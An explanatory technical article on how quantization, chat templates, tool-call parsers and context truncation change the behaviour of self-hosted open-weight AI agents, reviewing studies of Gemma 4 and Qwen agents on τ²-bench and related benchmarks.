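# Quantization and Serving Errors in Self-Hosted AI Agents

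## How a self-hosted agent turns model weights into actions

The developer of an open-weight language model publishes its weights, the billions of numbers that training produces, so that anyone can download and run it. People self-host such a model when they run it on their own machines or on rented machines they control. Many of them use it as an agent that reads files, runs commands or sends messages in a loop until it finishes a task.

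Model weights need an inference engine to load them and generate text. vLLM and SGLang are common engines on servers, and llama.cpp and Ollama are common on personal computers. An agent framework sends the engine messages and tool descriptions, then carries out the actions specified in the model's output. Operators usually also compress the weights to fit their hardware, which is called quantization. The model's developer chooses its own engine, framework and weight precision when it serves or evaluates the model, and this configuration is the reference deployment. Published benchmark scores and safety tests mostly describe the reference deployment. A self-hosted agent with the same model name may differ from it in all of these choices, so it may fail in ways that those tests don't show.

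Most operators set only a few inference options and leave the rest at their defaults. In *How Developers Configure LLM Inference*, Zine, Martinez and colleagues (2026) searched 5,398 public code repositories for inference settings and found that the median vLLM configuration explicitly sets four options, although engines expose dozens to hundreds. The study covered only Python files, so it missed flags set on the command line.

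### One request, step by step

An agent that looks after a server might have standing instructions that include the rule "ask before deleting", and two tools, one that lists the files in a folder and one that deletes a file. If a user types "delete the old log files", a well-behaved agent would list the folder, work out which logs are old, and ask the user to confirm before deleting anything.

The agent framework first assembles a list of messages, each with a role. The standing instructions have the role "system", and the user's request has the role "user". The framework then adds a description of each tool. Under the convention in Hugging Face's *Tool use* (Hugging Face runs the main public repository of open-weight models), a description gives the function's name, its arguments and their types, and a short statement of its purpose. The function's code stays in the framework, so the model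 receives only a description of the delete tool. A malformed description often makes the engine reject the request with an immediate error message. Leaving a tool out produces no such error. Without the listing tool, the model can't see what is in the folder and may guess file names.

Next, the chat template turns the messages and tool descriptions into one long text, because a chat model works by continuing a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The template is usually a short script that comes with the weights and that the engine runs. Special markers in the text show where each message starts and ends and who sent it. These markers differ between models. Hugging Face's *Chat templates* gives the example of Mistral-7B-Instruct and Zephyr-7B, which were built from the same base model but expect entirely different markers around a user's message.

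Wrong markers raise no error, because any text is valid input to a language model. Many templates end with a marker that opens the model's reply. Hugging Face warns that if this marker is missing, the model may continue the user's message instead of answering it. In the log-file case, the model could add "and the old backups as well", as though the user had typed it, and then act on it. Other mismatches are harder to spot. The agent may stay fluent and helpful but follow the rule about asking less reliably, because the rule is now in a format that wasn't in the model's training data.

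The text then has to fit the context window, the number of tokens the model can read at once. Each model has a maximum, but the operator may set a lower limit. Google gives a maximum of 256K tokens (262,144) for Gemma 4 31B, its largest open-weight model of that generation. One launch command in vLLM's recipe page for the model, *gemma 4 31B it*, sets the limit to 16,384, a sixteenth of that. When a long conversation outgrows such a window, the engine may refuse the request with an error, or some part of the software may cut text from the input (truncation) or replace earlier conversation with a summary (compaction). If the cut removes the standing instructions but leaves the user's request, the agent deletes the log files without asking. That is a sensible response to the text it received, but the operator, who may not know the instructions were cut, sees an agent that broke its rule for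 no reason.

*A First Look at Bugs in LLM Inference Engines* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes how an engine generates text. An input processor splits the input text into tokens, the engine produces new tokens one at a time, and an output processor turns them back into text. To choose each new token, the network scores every entry in its vocabulary, and the engine either takes the highest-scoring one or draws at random, favouring high scores. The engine then adds the chosen token to the text and repeats the calculation.

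Software errors at this stage are often easy to notice. Of 929 bugs that Liu and colleagues sampled from five engines, with reports up to December 2024, 65% were crashes, and the next largest group, 13%, was unexpected output. These figures cover only bugs that users noticed and reported, and crashes are hard to miss, so the true share of less obvious faults is probably higher. *Ekka* (Gu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) collects what it calls silent errors, in which the engine still returns an answer but the quality drops. In one case, a mistake in vLLM's attention code cut Gemma 3's accuracy on Hellaswag, a sentence-completion benchmark, by nearly 30%. It caused no crash or warning, and developers spent months on wrong diagnoses before they found it. Of 70 resolved reports in vLLM and SGLang, the largest group, 43.8%, showed up as a fall in benchmark accuracy.

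Even when generation goes well, the model's call to list the folder is still only text. In Hugging Face's example, the model writes the function's name and arguments as JSON, a standard notation for structured data, between an opening and a closing tag. According to the documentation of its vLLM parser, Gemma 4 uses a non-JSON notation of its own, in which argument names have no quotation marks, a special token encloses each string, and several calls follow one another with no separator. The tool-call parser is the code that finds such passages in the raw output and converts them to structured data for the framework. Each model family needs its own parser, and according to vLLM's *Tool Calling*, the operator should name the right one in a flag when starting the server.

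Leaving out a required flag produces a clear error. *How to enable auto-tool-choice and tool-call-parser for Gemma 3 (12B/27B)*, a post on the forum of the cloud host Koyeb, describes an error that rejected every request and listed the missing flags. The operators had set both options, but under variable names that Koyeb's ready-made installation did not recognise. Choosing the wrong parser is worse, because a parser that does not recognise the model's notation can leave the call in the reply as ordinary text. The framework then finds nothing to run, and the agent stops, having apparently announced what it was about to do. *vllm tool call parser*, a set of notes on running Gemma 4, points out that vLLM also has a parser for FunctionGemma, a different and much smaller Google model with a similar name. Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 lost tool calls on vLLM in a related way, between the model and the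 agent.

The template shows the model a notation for tool calls, and the parser looks for that notation in the output, so the two must match. No installer checks that they do. *The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems* (Cesarano and Monperrus, 2026) calls such links undeclared behavioral couplings and includes the link between a prompt and the output format as an example.

An engine can also prevent malformed calls through constrained decoding, which at each step allows only tokens that keep the output valid, such as those that spell the name of an existing tool. In vLLM, this depends on a setting in the request. If the request requires a tool call, the engine enforces the format and guarantees "a validly-parsable function call - not a high-quality one". If the request leaves the choice to the model, the output is unconstrained unless at least one tool is marked "strict". An earlier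 version of vLLM's *Tool Calling* shows that the engine used to accept the strict mark without acting on it, so the same request got constrained output from one release and unconstrained output from another, with no message in either case. Requiring a tool call would not fix the log-file agent either, because it would have to call a tool every time and could never ask for confirmation unless it had a tool for asking the user questions.

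In the last step, the framework looks up the function, runs it, and adds the result to the list of messages, because "a model cannot actually call the tool itself", as Hugging Face puts it. The sequence then starts again from the template. If the model names a tool that does not exist, the framework returns an error and the model can try again. But if it calls a real delete tool on the wrong file, the file is deleted and every component reports success. Some frameworks hold each delete call until a person approves it, which enforces the rule even if the model never read it.

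If turns are independent, a fault that occurs in 1% of turns will occur at least once in about 15% of sixteen-turn conversations.

### What quantization does to the weights

Developers commonly release weights as 16-bit numbers, often in the BF16 format. Quantization stores them with fewer bits, using 8 in the FP8 format and 4 in INT4. Four bits can distinguish only 16 values, so the software divides the weights into small groups and gives each group its own set of 16 evenly spaced levels. Suppose the levels for one group run from −0.8 to 0.7 in steps of 0.1. The software rounds a weight of 0.237 to 0.2. The file stores the number of the level, here 2, and records the step of 0.1 once for the whole group. When the engine needs the weight, it multiplies the two and gets 0.2, so the 0.037 lost in rounding is not recovered.

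The largest weight in the group sets the step. Adding a weight of 2.8 increases the step to 0.4, so 0.237 rounds to 0.4 and its error is more than four times as large. Smaller groups limit how many weights one outlier affects, but they require storing more steps. In *Flat Score, Amplified Failures*, Jang, Yang and colleagues (2026) used groups of 32 weights for Gemma 4 and groups of 128 for Alibaba's Qwen models. Both count as INT4, since that label specifies only the number of bits.

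Two methods that improve on plain rounding appear throughout the literature. GPTQ, which Frantar and colleagues published in 2023, rounds a layer's weights a few at a time and adjusts the remaining weights to compensate for the error so far. AWQ, which Lin and colleagues published in 2024, looks for the small share of weights that typically multiply large inputs and rescales them before rounding so that they lose less precision. Both methods need sample text to run through the model, and encyclopedia prose may well protect different weights from the ones that matter for tool calls.

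GGUF is the file format of llama.cpp, and it has its own quantization levels, such as Q8_0 and Q4_K_M. According to llama.cpp's *quantize*, Q8_0 averages 8.50 bits per weight for Meta's Llama 3.1 8B. The extra half bit stores the steps. A block of 32 weights takes 256 bits at 8 bits each, and a 16-bit step for the block brings the total to 272, or 8.5 per weight. Q4_K_M averages 4.89 bits because it uses more bits for some parts of the model than for others. It shrinks the file from 14.96 to 4.58 GiB and, on the project's test machine, raises generation speed from about 29 tokens a second to 72. AWQ and GGUF can also be used together. Qwen's documentation describes how to use the scales that AWQ computes when making a GGUF file.

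Rounding changes an agent's actions when the scores of the leading candidate tokens are close. The rounding errors in many thousands of weights partly cancel, and the remaining error makes each token's score slightly too high or too low. Suppose the log-file agent has listed the folder, and the top two candidates for the next token are one that begins a question to the user, scored 14.2, and one that begins a tool call, scored 14.0. A shift of 0.3 towards the tool call is enough to make the agent delete files instead of asking. If the gap were 5, the same shift would not change the choice. Jang and colleagues suggest that this is why their quantized agents mostly repeated mistakes that the 16-bit versions already made. The explanation fits their results, but they could not measure the gaps because their logs did not include token probabilities.

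### Memory, activations and the key-value cache

Operators accept the rounding because it saves memory. Gemma 4 31B has about 31 billion weights, which take about 62 GB at 16 bits (two bytes) each, 31 GB at 8 bits and 15.5 GB at 4 bits. Only the 4-bit version fits on a graphics card with 24 GB, a common size for the better consumer cards. Google lists higher figures of 69.9, 34.9 and 17.5 GB because it allows 20% for overhead.

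Besides the weights, the engine has to hold a key-value cache in memory. For every token it reads, it stores a set of numbers in each layer, the keys and values, so that it doesn't have to recompute them for each new token. The cache therefore grows with the conversation. *Gemma 3 Memory Requirements*, from University of Virginia Research Computing, puts the 16-bit weights of Gemma 3 27B at 64.8 GB and the cache at 5.5 GB for a 4K-token window, rising to 176 GB for 128K. Newer designs need less. Even so, *Gemma 4 31B and 26B A4B*, from the technical newsletter The Kaitchup, estimates that the cache for a full-length window takes more memory than the weights of Gemma 4 31B once they are quantized to 4 bits. An operator with one GPU will therefore shorten the window or quantize the cache as well.

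Quantization can reduce the precision of the weights, the cache and the activations (the intermediate results that one layer of the network passes to the next) separately. Weight quantization happens once, before anyone uses the model, so every request uses the same rounded weights. Activation quantization happens while the model runs, so the error varies with the input. Cache quantization rounds the stored record of the conversation, and the error carries into every later token computed from that record.

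Format labels often don't show whether the weights, activations or cache are quantized. Jang and colleagues rounded only the weights and left activations and cache at 16 bits in every run. Red Hat AI's *gemma-4-31B-it-FP8-dynamic* (2026) describes a file with both weights and activations rounded to 8 bits, so a good "FP8" result from Jang and colleagues may not apply to it. At 4 bits, the files that Google offers for vLLM quantize only the weights, while Red Hat AI's *gemma-4-31B-it-NVFP4* (2026) has both weights and activations at 4 bits. Memory tables can be ambiguous in the same way. The Virginia table lists the INT4 cache at about a quarter of its 16-bit size, which is correct only if the operator also quantizes the cache.

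### The reference deployment and three terms for failure

The reference deployment is the developer's own setup for serving or evaluating the model, including its number format, chat template, parser and context window. It can use fewer than 16 bits. Google, for example, publishes official 4-bit versions of Gemma 4 that were trained with simulated rounding, and says they perform nearly identically to the originals. Outsiders seldom know every detail of a developer's setup, so researchers use substitutes. Jang and colleagues compared their 4-bit agents with the same models at 16 bits on their own vLLM server. Gu and colleagues compared faulty engines with Hugging Face's Transformers library, whose plainer implementation they treat as correct. Comparing against a substitute isolates the effect of one change well, but it cannot reveal a fault that both setups share.

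A serving fault is an error caused by the software or settings around the model, not by its weights. In the log-file agent, a serving fault occurs when a short context window cuts off the instruction "ask before deleting", or when the wrong parser leaves a tool call in the reply as text. An amplified failure already occurs in the reference deployment but occurs more often in another deployment. If the agent fails to ask before deleting in 2 out of 100 trials on the developer's service and in 5 out of 100 after quantization, that failure is amplified. A new failure is of a kind that does not occur in the reference deployment. For example, an agent that had always used only its two tools might start to call a third that does not exist.

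"Serving fault" names a cause, while "amplification" and "new failure" describe a comparison, so one failure can fit two terms. A tool call lost because of the wrong parser, for example, is a serving fault and usually also a new failure. Damage from quantized weights is never a serving fault, and the evidence from Jang and colleagues suggests it is mostly amplification. Of 1,646 calls that a 4-bit Gemma 4 agent made to tools outside its list, only 3 (0.18%) named a tool that the 16-bit agent had never wrongly called.

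The cases that follow are grouped by whether quantization or serving amplified an existing failure or introduced a new one, because this determines what a developer's evaluation could have revealed. A careful test of the reference deployment can find a failure that later gets amplified, though it will underestimate the rate. It cannot find a fault in a parser that the developer does not use. The two kinds of failure can also be hard to tell apart. A failure that does not occur in 300 independent trials may still have a true rate of up to about 1%, at 95% confidence, so some failures that look new after quantization may be old ones that were too rare to appear in testing.

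## Gemma 4 and Qwen agents compared at 16, 8 and 4 bits

Researchers usually test quantized models on single questions, where 4-bit versions tend to score within a point or two of the originals. An agent makes many decisions in a row, so small errors could add up, but it also sees error messages and can try again. In July 2026, Jang and colleagues ran Gemma 4 and Qwen agents at 16, 8 and 4 bits on the same customer-service tasks and logged every tool call. The final scores barely changed, but one of the 4-bit agents made two and a half times as many calls to tools it did not have.

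### How the study worked

The tasks came from τ²-bench (tau-squared-bench), a benchmark in which the agent helps a customer played by a second language model. In the retail domain, the agent looks up and changes customer and order records, and the customer can only talk. In the telecom domain, the agent fixes problems with the customer's phone service, and the customer also has tools, for example to switch airplane mode on or off, run a speed test or check the SIM card. The agent can't do these things itself, so it has to ask the customer to do them.

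Each domain has 114 tasks, and Jang and colleagues ran every task four times, for 456 episodes per domain for each model at each precision. An episode ends when the customer closes the conversation, when ten of the agent's tool calls have failed, or after 300 steps. The agent passes if the database ends in the right state and a few task-specific conditions hold, with no partial credit.

Four models ran in both domains. Gemma 4 31B and Qwen 3.6 27B are dense models, which use all their weights for every token. Gemma 4 26B-A4B and Qwen 3.6 35B-A3B are mixture-of-experts models, which use only about 4 billion and 3 billion of their weights, respectively, for each token. Two older Qwen 3.5 models ran in telecom only, making ten combinations of model and domain. Qwen 3.6 27B at 16 bits always simulated the customer, so only the agent's precision changed.

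The logs contained two kinds of invalid call. In telecom, agents called tools that were not on their list. In retail, they called real tools with a customer or order ID that could not be found. The table shows each kind as a share of the agent's own tool calls.

| Domain | Agent | Score, 16-bit (%) | Score, 4-bit (%) | Invalid calls, 16-bit (%) | Invalid calls, 4-bit (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
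| Retail | Gemma 4 31B | 47.5 | 52.1 | 1.78 | 2.19 |
| Retail | Gemma 4 26B-A4B | 51.8 | 47.6 | 4.18 | 5.65 |
| Retail | Qwen 3.6 27B | 53.3 | 54.2 | 1.70 | 1.58 |
| Retail | Qwen 3.6 35B-A3B | 59.9 | 60.4 | 1.75 | 1.69 |
| Telecom | Gemma 4 31B | 66.7 | 65.4 | 19.51 | 38.26 |
| Telecom | Gemma 4 26B-A4B | 54.2 | 50.7 | 19.26 | 23.05 |
| Telecom | Qwen 3.6 27B | 96.3 | 96.9 | 0.38 | 0.47 |
| Telecom | Qwen 3.6 35B-A3B | 98.2 | 96.3 | 0.04 | 0.26 |
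| Telecom | Qwen 3.5 27B | 98.2 | 96.3 | 0.26 | 1.21 |
| Telecom | Qwen 3.5 9B | 91.6 | 95.2 | 0.61 | 0.43 |

### Scores stayed flat while invalid calls doubled

None of the ten score changes between 16 and 4 bits was statistically significant. Five scores went up and five went down. For seven of the ten, Jang and colleagues could also rule out a change of more than 7.5 points in either direction. The data for the other three, all with Gemma 4, were too noisy to rule out a real drop of several points.

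The study repeated one set of 456 episodes and used the resulting change in average score, about 1.5 points, as a rough measure of chance variation. That figure may be too low, because Gemma 4 31B scored 9.7 points higher in retail at 8 bits than at 16, and rounding is unlikely to improve a model that much.

At 4 bits, the share of invalid calls rose significantly from its 16-bit level in two combinations, both in telecom. It went from 19.5% to 38.3% for Gemma 4 31B and from 0.26% to 1.21% for Qwen 3.5 27B. It did not rise significantly in any of the four Qwen 3.6 combinations. At 8 bits, it did not rise significantly for any model, and Gemma 4 31B's share in telecom was slightly lower (17.0%) than at 16 bits.

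The Gemma 4 31B telecom agent's invalid calls rose from 649 to 1,646, a factor of 2.5. Their share of all calls only doubled, and the count rose faster because the 4-bit agent also made more calls per episode (9.4 instead of 7.3). The number of episodes that ended because the agent had reached the limit of ten failures rose from 5 to 46.

One pair of episodes shows how a 4-bit agent can fail. A customer abroad can't send picture messages. The 16-bit agent turns on roaming, asks the customer to run a network check, learns that the phone is on a 2G network, and asks the customer to switch to 4G and 5G. The messages then go through. The 4-bit agent reaches the same diagnosis about the network and gets the customer to make the same change. But along the way it tries to call the customer's own tool for testing picture messages, gets the error "not found", and repeats the same call three more times.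 Later it does the same with the customer's tool for checking the phone's network settings. The episode ends at the tenth failure, with a score of zero.

Part of the 2.5-fold increase in invalid calls comes from 4-bit agents getting stuck in loops. The agents always chose the highest-scoring token, so an agent that got one call wrong often produced the same call again. At 4 bits, the 46 episodes that hit the limit account for at least 460 of the 1,646 invalid calls, compared with about 50 of 649 at 16 bits. Without the episodes that hit the limit, the increase is roughly a factor of two.

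### The error budget

Jang and colleagues attribute the flat score to the benchmark's error budget, which allows ten failed calls per episode. When a call fails, the agent gets an error message and can continue, and the database doesn't change. At both precisions, the agent recovered 55% of the time after at least one failed call. The 4-bit agent had more failures to recover from, but the budget was usually large enough for it to do so.

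The scores were recalculated from the existing logs, counting an episode as a success only if the agent passed with no more than a given number of failed calls. For Gemma 4 31B in telecom, the 16-bit agent leads the 4-bit agent by 1.3 points with ten allowed failures, 7.5 points with five, and 16.7 points with two. Tightening the limit from ten to two lowers the 16-bit agent's score by about 10 points and the 4-bit agent's by about 25.

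In the other nine combinations, the gap never widened by more than 0.2 points. The explanation predicts this, since those agents made few extra invalid calls, but it means that only one combination shows the effect. All 46 episodes that hit the limit scored zero, yet the 4-bit agent was only 1.3 points behind overall, probably because it would have failed some of those tasks anyway.

Jang and colleagues conclude that 4-bit agents are riskier wherever mistakes have serious consequences, for example where an agent gets only one attempt or its actions can't be undone. The budget analysis supports this for deployments that stop after one or two errors, but the evidence is weaker for irreversible actions. Calls to missing tools never run, so the dangerous error is a valid call to the wrong tool or with the wrong arguments. τ²-bench would often catch that error when it checks the final database,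 because a later success message doesn't undo a wrong change. But scores did not fall significantly on the retail tasks, where only the agent makes changes.

This is somewhat reassuring, but the retail scores are too noisy to rule out a small rise in wrong changes. Even a small rise matters when each wrong change deletes a file or sends money. The final check also would not detect a wrong change that the agent noticed and reversed.

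### A check that sends invalid calls back to the model

Jang and colleagues also tried a fix on five models in telecom. Their software checks each tool call before it reaches the benchmark. If the tool isn't on the agent's list or the arguments don't fit its description, the software returns an error and asks the model to try again, up to three times. Constrained decoding would go further and stop the model from writing the name of a tool that isn't on the list.

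For Gemma 4 31B at 4 bits, the check cut the share of invalid calls from 38.3% to 2.9%, and no episode ran out of its error budget. The score rose by 5.9 points to 71.3%, above the 66.7% that the 16-bit agent scored without the check. At 16 bits, the check cut invalid calls from 19.5% to 0.4%, but the 2.2-point gain in score was not significant.

The number of invalid calls falls partly because the benchmark doesn't count those the check rejects first. The published logs also omit the text of the rejected attempts. The figures therefore show that the check keeps bad calls out, but not that the model stopped producing them.

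The score is better evidence, but it is one significant result out of fifteen (five models at three precisions). If the check did nothing, at least one of fifteen independent tests would still give a result at least that strong about 23% of the time. The result appeared in the one place the explanation predicted, which makes chance less likely. However, a direct comparison of the gains at 4 bits and 16 bits was inconclusive. The difference was 3.7 points, with a 95% interval from −3.2 to +10.7.

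The check did not raise the score of every model. With the mixture-of-experts version of Gemma 4 at 4 bits, it cut invalid calls from 882 to 217, but the score fell by 4.2 points, which is within the range of chance. Operators who add such a check should probably test it on the model they run.

### The logit-margin account

Why would rounding make an agent repeat its old mistakes more often? Jang and colleagues answer in terms of margins. At any step, the margin *m* is the score of the correct token minus the score of its strongest rival. In the earlier log-file example, with scores of 14.2 and 14.0, the margin was 0.2. Quantization adds a random amount η to that margin. They write the resulting change in the probability of an error as

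Δp(*m*) = E[σ(−(*m* + η)/τ)] − σ(−*m*/τ)

Here σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)) turns a margin into a probability. The scale τ sets how quickly errors become rare as the margin grows, and E averages over the possible values of η. They state that the change is largest when the margin is near zero.

The formula doesn't give that result. Suppose τ is 1 and the noise is +2 or −2 with equal probability. At a margin of zero, the agent errs 50% of the time before quantization. Afterwards the margin is either 2, where the agent errs 11.9% of the time, or −2, where it errs 88.1% of the time. The average is still 50%, as it would be at this margin for any noise that is symmetric around zero. The table gives the results for larger margins.

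| Margin | Error before (%) | Error after (%) | Change (points) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50.0 | 50.0 | 0.0 | 1.0 |
| 1 | 26.9 | 38.9 | +12.0 | 1.4 |
| 2 | 11.9 | 25.9 | +14.0 | 2.2 |
| 3 | 4.7 | 13.8 | +9.0 | 2.9 |
| 5 | 0.7 | 2.4 | +1.7 | 3.6 |

The increase in error probability peaks at a margin of about 1.7, where the agent is usually right but not by much. When the margin is below zero, noise lowers the error probability because it sometimes turns a wrong choice into the right one. At a margin of −2, the probability falls from 88.1% to 74.1%.

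The agents in the study always took the highest-scoring token, so their scale τ is effectively zero. With the same noise, the error rate then rises from 0% to 50% at a margin of 0.5, falls from 100% to 50% at a margin of −0.5, and doesn't change at a margin of 3. In this case, noise increases errors most at small positive margins and reduces them equally at small negative margins.

Quantization noise mostly changes close decisions, switching the model to its next most likely choice. That choice is often a mistake the model already made at 16 bits, which fits the finding that the 4-bit agent called the same wrong tools as the 16-bit agent.

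The error rate at 16 bits doesn't indicate how much damage to expect from quantization. The damage comes from narrow right decisions, which may not show up as errors at 16 bits. Narrow wrong decisions raise the 16-bit error rate, but noise improves them on average. The total damage depends on how many more narrow right decisions there are than narrow wrong ones, which can't be determined from the error rate.

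Models with similar error rates at 16 bits responded differently to quantization. In telecom, about 19% of each Gemma 4 model's calls were invalid at 16 bits. At 4 bits, the rate doubled for one model and rose by 3.8 points for the other, which was not a significant increase. Qwen 3.5 27B and Qwen 3.6 27B also started close together, at 0.26% and 0.38%, but only Qwen 3.5 27B got significantly worse. Jang and colleagues accept that a high error rate at 16 bits is a warning sign rather than a forecast. Their advice to measure it before quantizing is still sensible, but a low rate is weaker evidence of safety than they suggest.

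The ratio column gives the factor by which quantization multiplies each error rate. In this example, the factor is larger for errors that are rarer at 16 bits, up to a limit of about 3.8. An error that occurs once in 10,000 decisions at 16 bits would become nearly four times as common, but a test of a few hundred episodes could still miss it at both precisions.

The 4-bit agent's rate of invalid calls was between 1.3 and 2.0 times the 16-bit rate throughout the conversation, and both agents made fewer invalid calls in the longest contexts. The gap between them didn't widen towards the end, so these results don't support the alternative explanation that a quantized model loses track of its instructions as the conversation gets longer.

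The other result gives less support to Jang and colleagues' account. The rate of invalid calls rose by about 17.6 points per task, whether the 16-bit agent had made many invalid calls on that task or few. If the 16-bit rate tracked the number of close decisions, tasks with higher 16-bit rates should have worsened more. But four runs per task give only a rough estimate of the 16-bit rate, and that noise would hide some of any relationship.

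### Could the 4-bit agent have made a new kind of mistake?

The agents used only 24 wrong tool names in total. Of these, 23 were real tools on the customer's side, and the last was a slight misspelling of another customer tool. The agents were confusing their own tools with the customer's. Jang and colleagues take the small share of new names among the 4-bit agent's invalid calls (0.18%) as evidence that quantization creates almost no new failures, but the customer's limited number of tools could also explain it.

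There were so few possible names that the 16-bit agent had used nearly all of them by the end of its 649 invalid calls. If a tool made up 1% of an agent's wrong calls and the calls were independent, the chance of never seeing it in 649 calls would be about 0.15%. The real chance is higher because agents repeated themselves, but only a rare name could still have been new. The low figure is therefore weak evidence about whether quantization creates new failures where there are more ways to go wrong.

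The count also leaves out failures that involve no invalid call, such as giving a customer wrong information, skipping a step or ending the conversation too early. These mistakes would show up only in the final score. The study did not test whether the agents refused harmful requests less often after quantization.

Package names are a better place to look because models don't choose them from a fixed list. Programmers often ask a model for the command that installs a package, and the model sometimes names a package that doesn't exist. Attackers can publish malicious code under names that models tend to invent, so the install command may succeed where a call to a missing tool would fail.

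*Secure or Suspect?* (Haque, Lin and colleagues, 2025) tested Qwen coding models of five sizes, from 0.5 to 14 billion weights, at full precision, 8 bits and 4 bits. The models had to give commands that install packages in the Go programming language. On questions from Stack Overflow, the smallest model invented 40.6% of the packages it named at full precision, 43.0% at 8 bits and 96.1% at 4 bits. The rates for the 1.5-billion-weight model were 46.2%, 44.2% and 62.9%.

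Haque and colleagues conclude that quantization consistently increases invented packages, but their results include an exception. On the same questions, the 7-billion-weight model's rate of invented packages fell from 34.0% at full precision to 10.2% at 4 bits. It also suggested far fewer packages at 4 bits, 1,655 instead of 4,185, so the two rates describe different sets of answers. On their two other sets of prompts, the model's rate rose from 8 to 4 bits.

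The method for spotting invented packages is crude. It counted a package as real if its web address responded, but Go can sometimes install packages from addresses that don't respond, and some addresses that respond are not packages. It counted the placeholder "your package name" as real. For the 1.5-billion-weight model at 4 bits, 1,372 of the roughly 4,750 "invented" packages were file paths, which look more like badly formed commands than names the model made up.

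The study shows large increases in failure rate, at least for small models. It can't show whether the failures were new, because Haque and colleagues did not compare which names each model invented at each precision. The models also answered one question at a time, so they had no error messages to recover from. A study that had agents install packages themselves and compared the invented names across precisions would test Jang and colleagues' claim much more rigorously than a study of telecom tools can.

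### Other agent benchmarks

Two studies give the Gemma result some support. Both found a similar combination of flat scores and changed behaviour, though in older and smaller models.

*Can Compressed LLMs Truly Act?* (Dong, Tang and colleagues, 2025) tested fifteen models on a collection of agent tasks. They report that 4-bit quantization lowers performance by 1% to 3% on tool use and planning but by 10% to 15% on "real-world application", which covers text games, simulated science experiments and tool tasks. Their detailed results fit the claim about tool use reasonably well. On one tool-use test, Qwen2.5 7B scored 70.0 at 16 bits, 70.1 with AWQ and 71.0 with GPTQ, while InternLM2.5 7B scored 72.2, 68.6 and 71.8 respectively.

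The numbers support the claim about real-world tasks less clearly. Averaged over the five tasks, which measure how far an agent gets towards its goal, Qwen2.5 7B scored 26.5% before quantization, 26.6% with AWQ and 24.0% with GPTQ. InternLM2.5 scored 17.0% before quantization, 16.1% with AWQ and 17.8% with GPTQ. Scores on single tasks changed much more, in both directions. With AWQ, Qwen2.5 fell from 26.8% to 17.3% on the science tasks but rose from 8.2% to 19.7% on one text game. Each task has only 20 to 90 test cases, so much of this variation could be chance.

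As in the Gemma study, average scores stayed fairly steady while some component scores changed more. With AWQ, InternLM2.5's overall tool-use score fell by 3.6 points, but its score for writing plans in JSON fell from 73.7 to 45.3. Results also depended on the quantization method. On a planning benchmark, Qwen2.5 14B scored 0.69 both at 16 bits and with AWQ, but only 0.36 with GPTQ, which also uses 4 bits. An operator who reads that "4-bit" is safe for planning could therefore download a model that scores about half as high.

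Dong and colleagues' 16-bit scores for InternLM2.5 on long documents look wrong. The model scored much better with AWQ, for example 36.5 instead of 4.4 on questions that combine several documents. Rounding can't plausibly improve a model that much. A fault in how they ran or scored the 16-bit model seems more likely. If so, the comparison is weak evidence about the effects of quantization.

*Beyond Accuracy* (Mehboob, Shafique and colleagues, 2026) tested Mistral's coding model Devstral Small and three sizes of Qwen2.5-Coder as coding agents. It compared the 16-bit models with 4-bit AWQ and GPTQ versions on 115 programming-contest problems, with three runs per problem. The agent could run its code up to five times per problem and revise it.

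No model lost a statistically significant amount of accuracy, but the problems were so hard that there was little accuracy to lose. The best result was 13.9%, from the largest Qwen model at 16 bits, which succeeded in 48 of 345 attempts. With AWQ it succeeded in 37, a loss of nearly a quarter. Mehboob and colleagues could not distinguish this loss from chance after correcting for the number of comparisons, but an operator would care about a loss of that size.

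The agents' behavior changed more clearly than their scores. The smallest Qwen model solved 27 attempts at 16 bits, 17 of them without running its code. With AWQ it solved 25 and ran its code in every one. Someone who self-hosts the agent would get nearly the same score, but more model-written code would run on their machine.

By contrast, Devstral tried to use the tool less often after quantization, on 42.0% of attempts at 16 bits, 27.0% with AWQ and 21.4% with GPTQ. Even at 16 bits, most of these tool calls were badly formed, and only 8.7% of attempts included a valid one. The cause could be the model or the software that reads its tool calls, and the study did not separate the two. The mix of failures in Devstral's programs also changed significantly after quantization, with fewer crashes and more wrong answers and timeouts, though all three were already common at 16 bits.

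### Recovery from tool failures

Gemma 4 31B recovered from failed calls about as often at 4 bits as at 16, which largely explains why its score stayed flat. This result came from one benchmark with one set of instructions per domain. Hu (2026), in *Quantization Effects on Tool-Failure Recovery Vary Across Prompts and Evaluation Designs*, tested how much such results depend on the instructions and scoring.

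The study used Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B in two GGUF formats, with Q8_0 as the 8-bit version and Q4_K_M as the 4-bit version. The agents had 20 simple tasks, such as looking up an order and applying the customer's discount. Hu made one necessary tool call fail the first time but work if the agent repeated it. Hu also wrote five versions of the instructions.

Neither the 4-bit nor the 8-bit version of Qwen was consistently better at recovering from faults. On ten tasks that both could complete when there were no faults, the 4-bit version's recovery rate was 50 percentage points higher when the instructions were numbered rules, but the 8-bit version's was 35 points higher when they were short commands.

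For Llama with the short commands, whether the 8-bit or the 4-bit version did better depended on which tasks counted. Without faults, the 8-bit version could complete 19 of the 20 tasks and the 4-bit version only 10. When each version was scored only on the tasks it could complete, the 4-bit version recovered more often, by 17.5 points. On the nine tasks that both could complete, they recovered equally often. Over all 20 tasks, with a failure in the fault-free run counted as zero, the 8-bit version was ahead by 28.3 points.

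The result reversed again when Hu rescored the same logs and accepted only plain numbers as answers. The 4-bit Llama then led the 8-bit version by 15 points over all 20 tasks. The instructions had asked for a plain number, but the test software also accepted an unfinished calculation such as "200.0 * 0.5". Such calculations accounted for 30 of the 8-bit version's 38 successes and 3 of the 4-bit version's 20.

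The error budget in τ²-bench and the lenient answer format in Hu's tests each tolerate a kind of mistake that one version of the model makes more often, so the comparison depends on whether the operator's own software tolerates it too. The telecom result for Gemma 4 31B could also depend on how the agent's instructions were worded. Jang and colleagues didn't test whether the 4-bit agent would still call the customer's tools if its instructions made it clearer whose tools they were.

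Hu's study is small, with 20 similar tasks in one artificial environment. It has no 16-bit version for comparison, so it can't show whether quantization introduced a failure or amplified an existing one. Its most extreme result came from an exploratory test of a 3-bit version of Llama. With one version of the instructions, written as ordinary prose, the 3-bit agent failed all 32 episodes that contained a fault. In 31, it reported the temporary failure as permanent. With the same instructions, the 8-bit agent recovered in 41 of 47 episodes.

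The 3-bit agent did better with Hu's original instructions, recovering in 16 of 47 episodes. Only those instructions required the agent to make several attempts before declaring a tool unavailable. An explicit retry rule may therefore be a simple way to protect heavily quantized agents. However, the two sets of instructions also differed in other ways, and Hu did not test the effect of changing only that rule.

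## Refusals lost after quantization while output quality held

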